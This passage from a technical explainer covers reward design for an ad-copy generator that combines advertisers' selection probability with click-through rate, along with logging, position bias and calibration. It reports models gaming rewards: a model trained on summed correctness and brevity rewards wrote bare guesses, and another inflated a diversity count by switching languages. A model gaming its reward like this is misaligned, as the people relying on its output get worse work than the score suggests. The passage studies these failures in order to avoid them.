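This is the gain formula measured in seconds, minus the fixed time spent waiting and checking. The suggestion is worth showing only if $p$ exceeds that fixed time divided by the time an acceptance saves. If checking takes 4 seconds, waiting 1, writing 30 and editing 10, the fixed time is 5 seconds and an acceptance saves 20, so the threshold is 5/20, or 25%.

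In practice, Mozannar and colleagues used acceptance probability alone because they could not predict the times. Their best estimate of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. Using records from 535 programmers, they calculated that Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, 95% of which the programmers had rejected. Using $p$ this way is good for deciding whether to interrupt someone, but deciding which text to write also requires some idea of what each text is worth once accepted.

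### Powers, filters and sums

A developer who doesn't trust $p$ or can't estimate $v_0$ might choose a simpler formula. Several such formulas rank C first in this example, but for reasons that have little to do with the fallback.

| Formula | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTR alone | 3% | 5% | 4% | 2% | B |
| *p* × CTR | 1.8% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | A |
| √*p* × CTR | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.8% | C |
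| CTR, if *p* is at least 0.3 | 3% | removed | 4% | 2% | C |
| 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (CTR / 5%) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | all tie |
| *p* × (CTR − 2.5%) | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.6 | −0.4 | C |

The square root is the case $a = 1/2$ of $p^a v$, where the exponent $a$ sets how strongly selection counts. B ranks first when $a$ is below 0.32, C between 0.32 and 0.71, A between 0.71 and about 1.4, and D above that. So the square root has roughly the same effect here as the fallback correction. But no exponent can make D's score negative, and the square root doesn't account for the quality of the bookseller's own text, which affects what the right exponent is.

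A filter is easy to explain, and it makes sense where a text below some level of acceptance isn't worth anyone's time. Its weakness is the abrupt change at the threshold. If the estimate of $p$ for C fell from 0.4 to 0.29, C would go from ranking first to being rejected. Above the threshold, the formula gives no incentive to make a text more acceptable, since 0.31 counts the same as 0.9.

Systems with several rewards commonly add them, but the sum of these two numbers does not measure expected clicks. It gives a text credit for being selectable even if nobody would click on it, and credit for clicks even if no advertiser would run it. All four candidates tie at 0.6, although one would lose the bookseller clicks. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, identify a general problem with fixed weights,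 which turn very different combinations of rewards into the same number. Training then moves toward whichever reward is easiest to raise. They propose shifting weight during training toward rewards that are lagging or unstable. That suits goals with no natural basis for weighing one against another, but here the expected-value formula already determines how much a change in $p$ is worth in clicks.

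Another remedy is to put each reward on a common scale before combining them. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPO, a method that does this. If a developer rescaled $p$ and CTR by their averages and spreads across the four candidates and added the results, all four would tie again. Rescaling makes the units match, but it doesn't determine how much a selection is worth.

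*CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the online retailer JD.com trains a model to plan advertising videos. The reward is a weighted sum of predicted click-through rate level (0.60), correct format (0.25) and variety (0.15), with no term for a person's selection. A plan with a faulty format can still earn reward from the other two terms. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same weakness in a reward for a tool-using model, which earned points for supporting its answer with evidence even when the answer was wrong.

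Adding two rewards together can make a model much worse at its task, as an experiment in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 63% of new problems in at least one of four attempts. Training on the sum of the two rewards reduced this to 22%, and the model stopped working through the problems and wrote bare guesses, with an average response of 9 tokens.

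Reducing the weight on the easy reward to 0.1, with 0.9 on correctness, kept the model close to its correctness-only accuracy in only one of the four tested combinations of model size and extra reward. Part of the reason is the training algorithm, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same problem and divides the differences by their spread. If every response in the group is wrong, a short one gets the same advantage over the others whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5.

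Multiplication did not reliably solve the problem either. When each reward is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only if both conditions hold. Li, Woo and colleagues tested an equivalent rule, and accuracy collapsed in three of the four combinations. This rule gives no reward to a correct but long solution, so lucky short guesses were probably among the first responses rewarded. A product with partial credit did work. It gave 1 to a correct short answer, one half to a correct long one, and 0 to any wrong answer. With this reward, the larger model reached 58% accuracy, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

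A reward built from estimates of $p$ and $v$ is less prone to this failure, because an ordinary advertisement has some chance of selection and some chance of a click. The failure is much more likely if a developer multiplies raw records of ticks and clicks, which are mostly zeros. The developer could give the equivalent of partial credit by adding a small constant to $p$ before multiplying. This has a practical justification, since a rejected text can still give the bookseller an idea for her own.

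### Why a Bradley-Terry score can't be multiplied

All these formulas assume that $v$ is a click-through rate, but the reward model that Jiang and colleagues trained produces a score with no natural zero. Suppose it gives A a score of 0, B 0.5 and C 0.3. Adding 1 to every score, or subtracting 1, changes none of the model's predictions but changes each score's product with $p$.

| Scores for A, B, C | Score × *p* for A, B, C | Highest |
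|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.3 | 0, 0.10, 0.12 | C |
| 1, 1.5, 1.3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.52 | A |
| −1, −0.5, −0.7 | −0.60, −0.10, −0.28 | B |

Three equally valid versions of one reward model give three different winners. Negative scores are the worst case because they reverse the effect of selection. If two texts both score −1, and advertisers select one 80% of the time and the other 20%, their products are −0.8 and −0.2, so training would favour the text that advertisers usually reject. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the arbitrary constant can differ between prompts, so adding a single large number to every score doesn't solve the problem.

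People do multiply such scores, sometimes with good results. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplied a Bradley-Terry-type score by a number between 0 and 1 for how much a response differed from the model's other responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model compares responses, the win rate rose from 48.7% with the quality score alone to 55.2%. Adding the two rewards after standardizing them gave 53.2%, though the sum did slightly better on a different test with hard prompts. They chose multiplication partly because it doesn't require the two rewards to be on similar scales, but it still requires the quality score to have a meaningful zero. Perhaps most of their scores were positive, in which case multiplying at least gave a higher reward to the more distinct of two equally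 good responses.

One repair is to convert scores to click-through rates before using $p$. The bookseller's own text can serve as the anchor, because its score contains the same unknown constant as the candidates' scores. If past data show that a lead of one point goes with a CTR about 20% higher, a candidate one point ahead of a 2.5% text should get about 3%. The gain formula then works as before. (This needs a set of texts with both scores and measured rates, and the conversion may not hold for texts unlike them.)

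Another option is to use $p$ earlier, when labelling the pairs that train the reward model. The developer would mark the text with the higher $p(v - v_0)$ as the winner, rather than the one with the higher CTR. C would then beat both A and B, and the resulting score would already include selection, so it wouldn't need to be multiplied by $p$. This may be closest to what Jiang and colleagues had in mind, since their proposal is about training the reward model. The drawback is that a label records only which text won, so C's narrow win over B counts as much as its wide win over D.

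The developer can also add the logarithms of $p$ and $v$, since $\log pv = \log p + \log v$. Adding a constant to the score of every text for one prompt doesn't affect the ranking, so a Bradley-Terry score can replace $\log v$ even though its zero is arbitrary, as long as its scale is right. If the score were exactly $\log v$, the model would predict that a 5% text beats a 3% text five times out of eight. With 2,000 showings each, the 5% text would win more than 99 times in 100. A reward model that could distinguish the two texts would therefore give the 5% text a much larger lead than the difference in $\log v$, and $\log p$ would count for too little. To correct this, the developer has to estimate one number, how many points of score correspond to a given ratio of click-through rates.

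### Logarithms and the drift penalty

The log form also has a useful property when training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a reward $u$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, Wang and colleagues use the standard result that the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(u(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With $u = \log p + \log v$, the second factor becomes $(pv)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies each text's original probability by $pv$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference model is equally likely to write A, B or C, the trained model writes them 41%, 23% and 36% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the shares are about 76%, 0.2% and 23%.

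If the reference model wrote a huge number of drafts, advertisers selected some of them, and Facebook showed each selected draft once, each text would get some share of the clicks. When $\beta$ is 1, the trained model writes each text with a probability equal to that share.

Using $pv$ as the reward makes the result depend on units. With a $\beta$ of 1, a CTR entered as the fraction 0.03 leaves the model almost unchanged, while entering it as 3, in per cent, makes the reward's effect on the model a hundred times stronger. The log form avoids this because changing units only adds a constant, which cancels. It also gives equal weight to equal proportional differences, whether a good CTR in the industry is 0.3% or 3%.

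But the log form counts proportional differences equally even for texts that people almost never select. Raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, although the first change brings almost no extra clicks. Small probabilities are also hard to estimate accurately. A minimum value for $p$, such as 1%, limits both problems. The log form also cannot use the gain directly, because D's gain is negative and has no logarithm. It can use the log of the whole expected CTR, $v_0 + p(v - v_0)$, which is positive and includes the fallback.

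Wang and colleagues used logarithms for a different problem, training a model to be both helpful and harmless. They turned each score into a probability that the response is good, $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary constant. They then added the logs of the two probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the two judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless.

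In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Multiplying the chances gives 0.81 and about 0.45, so the balanced response scores much higher. In their experiments, this method did better than a weighted sum of raw scores at every level of drift they compared. The rule that failed for Li, Woo and colleagues is also a logical "and", but it gives no credit for coming close.

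Selection and clicks fit this approach better than helpfulness and harmlessness do. The chance that the bookseller selects a text and a given reader then clicks on it is exactly $p$ times the text's CTR once selected. This requires no independence assumption, because a reader can click on a text only after the bookseller selects it.

A developer could also use the bookseller's own text as the reference. Then $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the chance that the candidate would beat her text, and multiplying by $p$ gives the chance that she selects the candidate and it wins, if selection and winning are independent. This product does not reflect how many clicks the win is worth, and it still gives some credit to a text that usually loses. Subtracting one half from the chance of winning before multiplying would fix the problem of crediting likely losers. A near-copy would then get no reward,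 and a text like D would get a negative one.

### Several texts on one screen

So far the bookseller has considered one candidate at a time. On a slate, the candidates compete, so the chance of selecting one depends on the others. The usual way to describe a single choice among several options is the multinomial logit model, which gives each option $i$ a positive attraction weight $w_i$. The chance of choosing it from a slate $S$ is

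$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{w_0 + \sum_{j \in S} w_j},$$

where $w_0$ is the weight of the bookseller's own text. If $w_0$ is 1, a candidate with selection probability $p$ when shown alone has the weight $p/(1-p)$. This gives 1.5 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.667 for C.

| Option | Weight | Chance when shown alone | Chance with A, B and C together | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own text | 1 | – | 29% | 2.5% |
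| A | 1.5 | 60% | 44% | 3% |
| B | 0.25 | 20% | 7% | 5% |
| C | 0.667 | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The value of a slate is the average CTR of its options, weighted by the chance of choosing each. Showing all three candidates gives 3.20%, only a little better than the 3.10% from showing C alone. Showing just B and C gives 3.35%. A is better than the bookseller's own text, but beside B and C it mostly takes selections away from them.

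In this model, adding a text to a slate raises the slate's value only if the text's CTR is higher than that value. A's CTR of 3% is below the slate's value of 3.35%, so A should be left out. Adding D to B and C would cut the value to 2.44%, slightly less than the value of showing the bookseller nothing.

A reward based on each text's separate gain would not reflect this, because A on its own gains 0.3 points. The developer could instead set each text's reward to the value of the whole slate minus the value of the slate without that text. On the slate of three, A's reward is then −0.15 points, B's is +0.14 and C's is about +0.20. This method requires more calculation and makes each text's reward depend on what else the model wrote.

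The model is unreliable for similar texts. If the slate contained C and a near-copy of it, the formula would put the chance of selecting either one at 57%, up from 40% for C alone. Yet a bookseller who doesn't want C is unlikely to want it just because it appears twice. The developer should either give near-copies one shared weight or use a more elaborate model that groups similar texts.

Meta's tool also differs from the model in that advertisers can select several texts and let the delivery system test them. The resulting CTR is closer to that of the best selected text than to an average.

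Suppose the bookseller always keeps her own text and decides on each candidate separately with the original probabilities, and the system finds the best variation immediately. The expected CTR with A, B and C on the slate is then 3.62%. Without A it would be 3.48%, so A now adds 0.14 percentage points where it previously did harm. D no longer does harm, but it adds nothing. In real testing, a weak text can still do harm, because it uses up some showings before the system drops it, and a bookseller who has ticked three boxes may be less willing to tick a fourth.

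Automatic testing also makes variety valuable, because nobody knows a text's CTR in advance. Suppose each candidate is equally likely to turn out at 2% or 4%, and the bookseller selects two of them alongside her own 2.5% text. If the two are near-copies, they have the same CTR, and the best of the three averages 3.25%. If they take unrelated approaches, at least one reaches 4% three times out of four, and the average rises to about 3.63%, even though the individual texts are no better. With four candidates, the average would be 3.91% if they were unrelated and still 3.25% if they were near-copies.

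Training on a quality score alone tends to remove this variety. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model that way, the average number of distinct answers it gave to the same prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. With their combined reward, it was 5.49. They also asked a larger model four times where to shop for a leather wallet. It answered "Amazon" every time before training with the combined reward, and named three different shops afterwards.

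They measure a response's variety as the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. If two of four advertisements make the same offer in different words, each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. Counting new word sequences took less computation but was easier for the model to exploit. In mathematics, the model often raised that count by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. An advertising model could raise it with unusual phrasing, leaving the bookseller to choose among several versions of one offer.

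## Recording selections and estimating the chance of being chosen

To use any of these formulas, a developer has to estimate *p* from records of what people selected and what they passed over. These records need to contain more than a list of texts with a yes or no beside each.

### What to record

Suppose the bookseller ticks one of three texts. The log should contain all three, because beating two strong alternatives is better evidence than beating two weak ones. It should also contain the box in which each text appeared, her own text (which was another option), a code that identifies her account, and the versions of the model and the screen. It should record when each text appeared, how long it stayed in view, and when she made her choice. Later entries should record the exact wording she used, whether Facebook delivered it, and when she withdrew it, if she did.

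Time in view is the best evidence most systems have of whether someone read a text, but it is hard to interpret. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied the summaries that search engines now write above their results. A user may spend more than 30 seconds on a web page below the summary because the summary didn't answer the question, or because it made them curious to read more. The researchers also asked users to rate their satisfaction with the summary from one to five, and collected 6,589 such records from a working search engine. Similarly, a bookseller who looks at a text for a minute may like it or be trying to work out what it means. Asking a small sample of advertisers for their reasons would help a developer interpret the rest of the log.

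People's reports of their choices can also differ from what they did. In the Airbnb trial, reviewers compared each support agent's statement about adopting a suggested reply with the message the agent sent. Zhao and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.775, compared with only 0.721 for an older process in which people labelled past conversations in spreadsheets. So the log should include both the message and the agent's statement about it. Agents' statements about adoption were about as consistent after the conversation as during it, so a developer can ask for reasons later without delaying the customer.

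The log also has to record which of the model's candidates people saw. At JetBrains, a company that makes programming software, only 31% of the code completions that the model generates reach the screen, and programmers accept 31% of those. The acceptance rate is therefore 31% of the completions shown, or about 10% of those generated. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and describes small models trained to hide completions that programmers would probably reject. To train new versions, the researchers had to switch off the existing ones, because otherwise the data would contain only completions that the old models had let through. An advertising tool that hides texts with a low estimated *p* has the same problem, because its data can't show which of the hidden texts advertisers would have liked. The developer could collect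 this information by turning the filter off for a small random share of slates.

### Labels for unclear cases

A text that the bookseller never read was clearly not delivered, but that doesn't show whether she would have liked it. A developer can therefore give each example an *evidence weight*, a number that sets how strongly the example counts in training without changing its label. The table lists a suggested label for each case and how much the case reveals about the text.

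| What happened | Label for predicting delivery | Evidence about the text |
|---|---|---|
| On screen but never read | Not selected | None |
| Read and ignored | Not selected | Weak, against |
| Explicitly dismissed | Not selected | Strong, against |
| Edited before use | Selected in edited form | Depends on the edit |
| Used only as inspiration | Not selected | Weak, in favour |
| Selected, then deleted before delivery | Not selected | Strong, against |
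| Delivered, then deleted | Selected, with the time of withdrawal | Depends on the reason |

In most systems, the line between unread and ignored outputs is a guess. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer asked for another one or did nothing for 30 seconds. This rule would also count a suggestion as rejected if the programmer had stepped away from the computer. Meta's tool also has an unclear case, because leaving another box empty isn't a rejection if the bookseller has already reached the limit of five variations.

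A developer can detect inspiration by comparing the text that the bookseller finally writes with the candidates she saw. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which similarity between a suggestion and the code the programmer then wrote was among the strongest predictors of acceptance. This similarity is known only after the final text is written, so a developer can use it to label a choice but not to predict one. Late deletions need a similar comparison. The log used in the paper followed changes to accepted code only until the next suggestion, so code that a programmer deleted an hour later still counted as accepted. For an advertisement, the developer should keep recording changes until the campaign ends.

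De Moor and colleagues use three measures that treat these cases differently. The *accept rate* is the number of completions that programmers accept divided by the number shown. The *cancel rate* is the number they explicitly cancel, for example by pressing the escape key or moving the cursor, divided by the number shown. It counts only explicit cancellations because these are more likely to indicate annoyance than typing on. The *ratio of completed code* is the number of characters the tool inserted divided by all the characters written.

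The accept rate and the ratio of completed code can move in opposite directions. In randomized tests with between 62 and 151 programmers in each group, the model that hides completions raised the accept rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The ratio of completed code fell by 10% to 14%, but the falls were not statistically significant. A second model, which decides whether to request a completion at all, was tested with about 1,750 programmers in each group. The accept rate rose by 2.7% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant changes. Programmers would evidently have used some of the completions they were no longer shown.

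Al Awad and colleagues report that acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2% after they added a filter that blocked 35% of requests. If the filter had blocked only suggestions that programmers would have rejected, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have risen to about 28%. The rest of the increase probably has another cause, because the study compared two periods rather than random groups, and only nine people used the tool regularly.

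### Learning from edits

An edit contains more information than a tick. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use it. The developer can train the model to write the edited text, treat the edited text as the winner of a comparison with the original, or use the size of the edit as a penalty that the model should reduce.

Each has a weakness. Suppose the bookseller changes "Free delivery on every thrilling new book!!!" to "Delivery on every thrilling new book!!!" because she charges for delivery. She still isn't proud of the advertisement, and a model trained to imitate it will learn the exclamation marks too. Comparing the two versions is safer, because it assumes only that the new one is better. The size of the edit is misleading here, because removing the exclamation marks and changing a few adjectives would have counted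 as a bigger edit than deleting the one word that made the advertisement false. The edit size is also zero for any text she leaves unchanged, whether she was delighted with it or never read it.

To justify the comparison, Misra and colleagues assume that people edit in the right direction more often than in the wrong one. If $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a user turns text $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_\star$ is the best model for that user, the assumption is

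$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_\star(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y \mid x)}.$$

If the best model is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, a user is three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to do the reverse. Pairs of original and edited texts then follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Since no single use of edits is best for every user, Misra and colleagues train several models and use an algorithm that gradually shifts towards the one whose drafts need the least editing. In tests with simulated users, this did better than using any one of the three signals alone.

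Users' edits don't always improve a text. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes another Airbnb system, which writes short notes during a support case. Agents can correct the notes, and the system stores each note before and after the edit. Some edits reflect one agent's taste or the needs of a single case, so a language model checks every edited note for correctness and completeness, and people review a sample. If a note fails, a stronger language model rewrites it. The old and new versions are then compared, and only pairs with a clear improvement are added to the training data.

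On 1,200 past cases, training on these pairs raised the completeness score of the summaries from 0.824 to 0.842. The overall score, which also includes truthfulness and brevity, rose from 0.879 to 0.885. The improvement is statistically significant but small. A language model also did the final scoring, so part of the gain could come from learning to write summaries that such models rate highly. The baseline model had not learned from any edits, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

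If the bookseller rewrites half of a candidate ad and the edited version gets a CTR of 5%, the developer shouldn't record 5% for the original, because the clicks belong to the edited version. A reasonable approach is to count lightly edited candidates as selected, treat heavily edited ones as inspiration, and have someone check whether the line between light and heavy edits makes sense.

### From choices to a probability

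The usual estimator assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies this idea to many kinds of human behaviour, from comparing two options to switching off a robot. Its formula is the multinomial logit model again, with $e^{\beta r(c)}$ as the attraction weight of option $c$, where $r(c)$ is how good the option is for the person and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty. If two options differ in value by one point, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when $\beta$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

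Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula. If we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within a certain distance of the best option, the formula is the distribution that assumes the least beyond that fact. A larger distance gives a smaller $\beta$. However, $\beta$ and $r$ appear only as a product, so choices alone can't show whether someone has weak preferences or picks carelessly. The developer can still predict *p*, which depends only on the product, but the ambiguity matters if the developer wants to treat the choices as evidence of quality.

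The formula also requires the right set of options. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody observes the options directly, a wrong guess about them can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. If the developer assumes that the bookseller was choosing among three candidates, the model leaves out her other options, such as running her own text, asking for more candidates, or not advertising that day.

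Since Meta's advertisers can tick several boxes, it is simpler to model each tick as a separate yes or no. One suitable model is

$$p = \sigma\big(u(x, y) + b_k + a_j\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The first term, $u(x,y)$, is the appeal of text $y$ for advertisement $x$, which a language model can learn to predict. The second, $b_k$, is the effect of appearing in box $k$, and $a_j$ is how readily advertiser $j$ selects anything. The developer sets $b_1$ to zero and makes the $a_j$ average zero, because otherwise one could add a constant to one term and subtract it from another without changing any prediction.

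To fit the model by maximum likelihood, the developer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose ten booksellers see a text and six select it. If *p* were 0.5, the chance of that exact sequence of choices would be $0.5^6 \times 0.5^4$, or about 0.00098. With a *p* of 0.8 it would be 0.00042, and with 0.6 it is 0.00119, the highest possible. For one text this only recovers the observed rate, but the generator keeps writing texts that nobody has seen before. The model therefore shares information across texts, and training adjusts $u$, $b$ and $a$ together to maximize

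$$\sum_i \big[s_i \log p_i + (1 - s_i)\log(1 - p_i)\big],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the advertiser selected candidate $i$ and 0 otherwise. Evidence weights can multiply each term in the sum.

### The advantage of the first box

If people tick the first acceptable text and stop reading, a text in the first box has an advantage because of its position. In an invented example, a tool shows two texts 1,000 times each. The text about the weekend appears in the first box 900 times and in the third 100 times, while the text about gifts appears in the first box 100 times and in the third 900 times.

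| Text | Selected when first | Selected when third | Overall rate in this log | Overall rate in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | 50% | 20% | 47% | 35% |
| Gift | 60% | 27% | 31% | 44% |

The log makes the weekend text look much better, although booksellers prefer the gift text in either box. With a random order, each text appears equally often in each box, and booksellers select the gift text more often.

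The model can also correct for position after selections are recorded. Moving from the first box to the third divides the odds of selection, $p/(1-p)$, by four, from 1 to 0.25 for the weekend text and from 1.5 to 0.375 for the gift text, so $b_3$ is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39. The gift text's $u$ is higher by $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. The correction works because each text sometimes appeared in each box. If the weekend text had always been first and the gift text always third, the recorded selection rates would be 50% and 27%, and the developer couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the boxes.

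Random order moves texts that advertisers like into boxes where they get less attention, so a developer might shuffle only one slate in ten and mark those slates in the log. Zhao and colleagues showed their two suggested replies in random order, so an agent's habit of picking the first one couldn't consistently favour either.

The reward for a new text shouldn't depend on which box it appears in. If the tool shows texts in random order, the developer can average *p* over the boxes, which gives 35% and 44% here.

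### Lenient and strict choosers

Some advertisers select nearly every text they see, and others select almost none. Without the term $a_j$, a text that mostly went to lenient advertisers would seem more appealing than it is. An advertiser's observed rate is unreliable when she has made only a few choices. If a new bookseller has selected both texts she has seen, her true rate is unlikely to be 100%. Suppose the average rate is 40% and the developer adds ten imaginary earlier choices at that rate, four of them selections. Her estimated rate is then (2 + 4) / (2 + 10), or 50%. As she makes more choices, the estimate depends more on her own behaviour.

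Leniency also changes how much a text's appeal affects the reward. Take two texts whose $u$ differs by one point. A lenient bookseller who selects the less appealing one 90% of the time would select the other 96% of the time. For a strict bookseller, the chances might be 5% and 12.5%. If the reward is *p* × *v*, the lenient bookseller's model should mostly favor the text with the higher CTR, since she will probably accept either one. For the strict bookseller, the more appealing text would earn the higher reward unless its CTR was less than half the other's.

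People can also differ in how much the text affects their choice. To represent this, the model can multiply $u$ by a separate $\beta_j$ for each advertiser, which would be close to zero for someone who ticks boxes at random. Estimating $\beta_j$ takes far more choices than estimating leniency. In Meta's ten-week test, advertisers created fewer than 20 variations each on average, so a developer would probably have to estimate it for groups, such as small shops or agencies. Choices by the same person also tend to resemble each other, so resampling single completions would make the results look more certain than they are. De Moor and colleagues therefore resampled whole users to calculate statistical significance.

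### How well people can predict selection

The most detailed evidence comes from programming. Jiang, Li and colleagues used about 66,000 suggestions that 113 programmers at a large technology company received over six months. They trained a small neural network on the first 80% of the records and tested it on the last 20%. It correctly predicted whether a programmer would accept a suggestion 97.3% of the time.

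That result is less impressive than it sounds, because programmers accepted only about one suggestion in ten, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. More informatively, 86% of the network's predicted acceptances were correct, and it found 86% of all acceptances. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, its accuracy was 92.2%. A general language model given the same information did no better than guessing on that set.

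The network could not distinguish between two suggestions for the same programmer at the same moment. It would give both the same probability, because none of its twelve inputs described the suggestion itself. The inputs included the programmer's past acceptance rate, the project's past acceptance rate, the usual interval between suggestions and the version of the programming software. The researchers had tested a suggestion's length and its similarity to the code before it, but neither differed significantly between accepted and rejected suggestions.

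A predictor that gives every candidate on a slate the same *p* can't teach a model what to write, because multiplying all their values by *p* leaves their order unchanged. The predictor that Al Awad and colleagues built has this limitation because it runs before the model writes anything and uses only signals such as typing speed and recent acceptances. It would rank a random accepted suggestion above a random rejected one about 73% of the time. An estimator used to train a generator should be tested on whether it can predict which of several texts on one slate the advertiser will select, and neither result measures that.

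The software version was the network's most important input, and leaving it out reduced accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. It stood in for the version of the underlying language model, which the company kept confidential. Programmers accepted more suggestions in older versions, which the company attributes to the model's training data falling behind newer code libraries. An estimate of *p* can therefore go out of date even if people's tastes don't change. It may also work only for people already in the data. For one dataset, de Moor and colleagues put different programmers in the training and test sets, which is a better check for a tool that keeps gaining new users.

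### Why the probabilities have to be accurate

An estimate is *calibrated* if it matches how often people select the text. For example, people should select about 30% of the candidates given a *p* of 30%. A model can rank texts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every *p* were twice its true value, the ranking by *p* × *v* would not change, but overstating *p* more for one class of text than for others can distort it.

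Suppose the estimator is right about plain texts but gives prize-draw texts twice their true chance of selection.

| Class | True *p* | Estimated *p* | CTR | True *p* × CTR | Estimated *p* × CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 40% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Prize draw | 20% | 40% | 4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

At first, one text in ten is about a prize draw. The average estimate is 40% and advertisers select 38%, so comparing the two averages shows little error. But the reward favours prize draws, so training makes the generator write more of them. If they come to make up nine texts in ten, advertisers select 22% of the texts, and the average reward rises from 1.42% to 1.58% while the true product falls from 1.34% to 0.86%.

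The developer should check calibration separately for each kind of text, and check it again on new selections after the generator changes, because a check on the old log can't reveal errors about texts that were rare when the log began. It's also best to check each kind of advertiser separately, since errors for small shops and large agencies can cancel out in a combined check.

Common methods of training classifiers can distort the probabilities. Because acceptances were rare, Jiang, Li and colleagues gave them more weight in training, in proportion to the share of rejections. This should worsen calibration, although they expected it to help. With weights of 0.9 for acceptances and 0.1 for rejections, a suggestion with a true chance of 10% gets a prediction of 50%, because the weights multiply the odds by nine. This is harmless for a yes-or-no filter with a suitable threshold, but to compute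 *p* × *v*, the developer would have to divide the predicted odds by nine or train without the weights.

They also present a low cross-entropy, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes, as evidence of good calibration. But their values change with the threshold that separates predicted acceptances from rejections, which couldn't happen if they had calculated cross-entropy from the predicted probabilities. The values are close to those obtained by treating every prediction as certain, so they mostly reflect the error rate.

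Al Awad and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.139. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Predicting the average acceptance rate for every suggestion would have scored about 0.150, so their probabilities were only slightly more useful than that average.

### How the screen and the question change a choice

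Even a well-calibrated *p* describes choices made on a particular screen in answer to a particular question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested how much such details matter in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid, where the vehicle lost points for moving and gained points for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone the same scoring rules, so differences between groups should come from how people turned those rules into choices.

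Someone can judge a path by the points it collects or by how good its decisions are. These judgments can differ, as when a person wins money on a lottery ticket that wasn't worth buying. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the screen showed either the points or a measure of how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told the participants to use the number, but their choices shifted significantly toward whichever measure they saw.

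Training had a similar effect in groups of ten. But when people then judged paths in a different game, only the training about points still had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that the other calculation was too tiring. Changing the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred moved choices significantly toward points, but asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question intended to encourage one way of judging significantly encouraged another.

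The groups were small and the task was artificial, so the sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to advertising. But the bookseller might also choose differently if she were asked "Which text sounds like your shop?" instead of "Which text will get more clicks?" Her answers to the first question would give more information about tone, which she can judge better than the model can. The second requires a forecast that people don't seem to make well.

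If the screen shows a predicted CTR beside each text and advertisers simply tick the highest number, *p* × *v* still gives the expected clicks for that screen, but the selections no longer reflect the advertisers' own judgement. A *p* estimated from those selections would also be wrong for a screen without the numbers. Boxes that are already ticked when the page opens would also change the estimate, because advertisers would then select texts by doing nothing. When a developer redesigns the screen, keeping the old version running for a random group of advertisers for a while helps to distinguish changes in selections caused by the design from those caused by the texts.

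## Estimating outcomes when only chosen outputs have them

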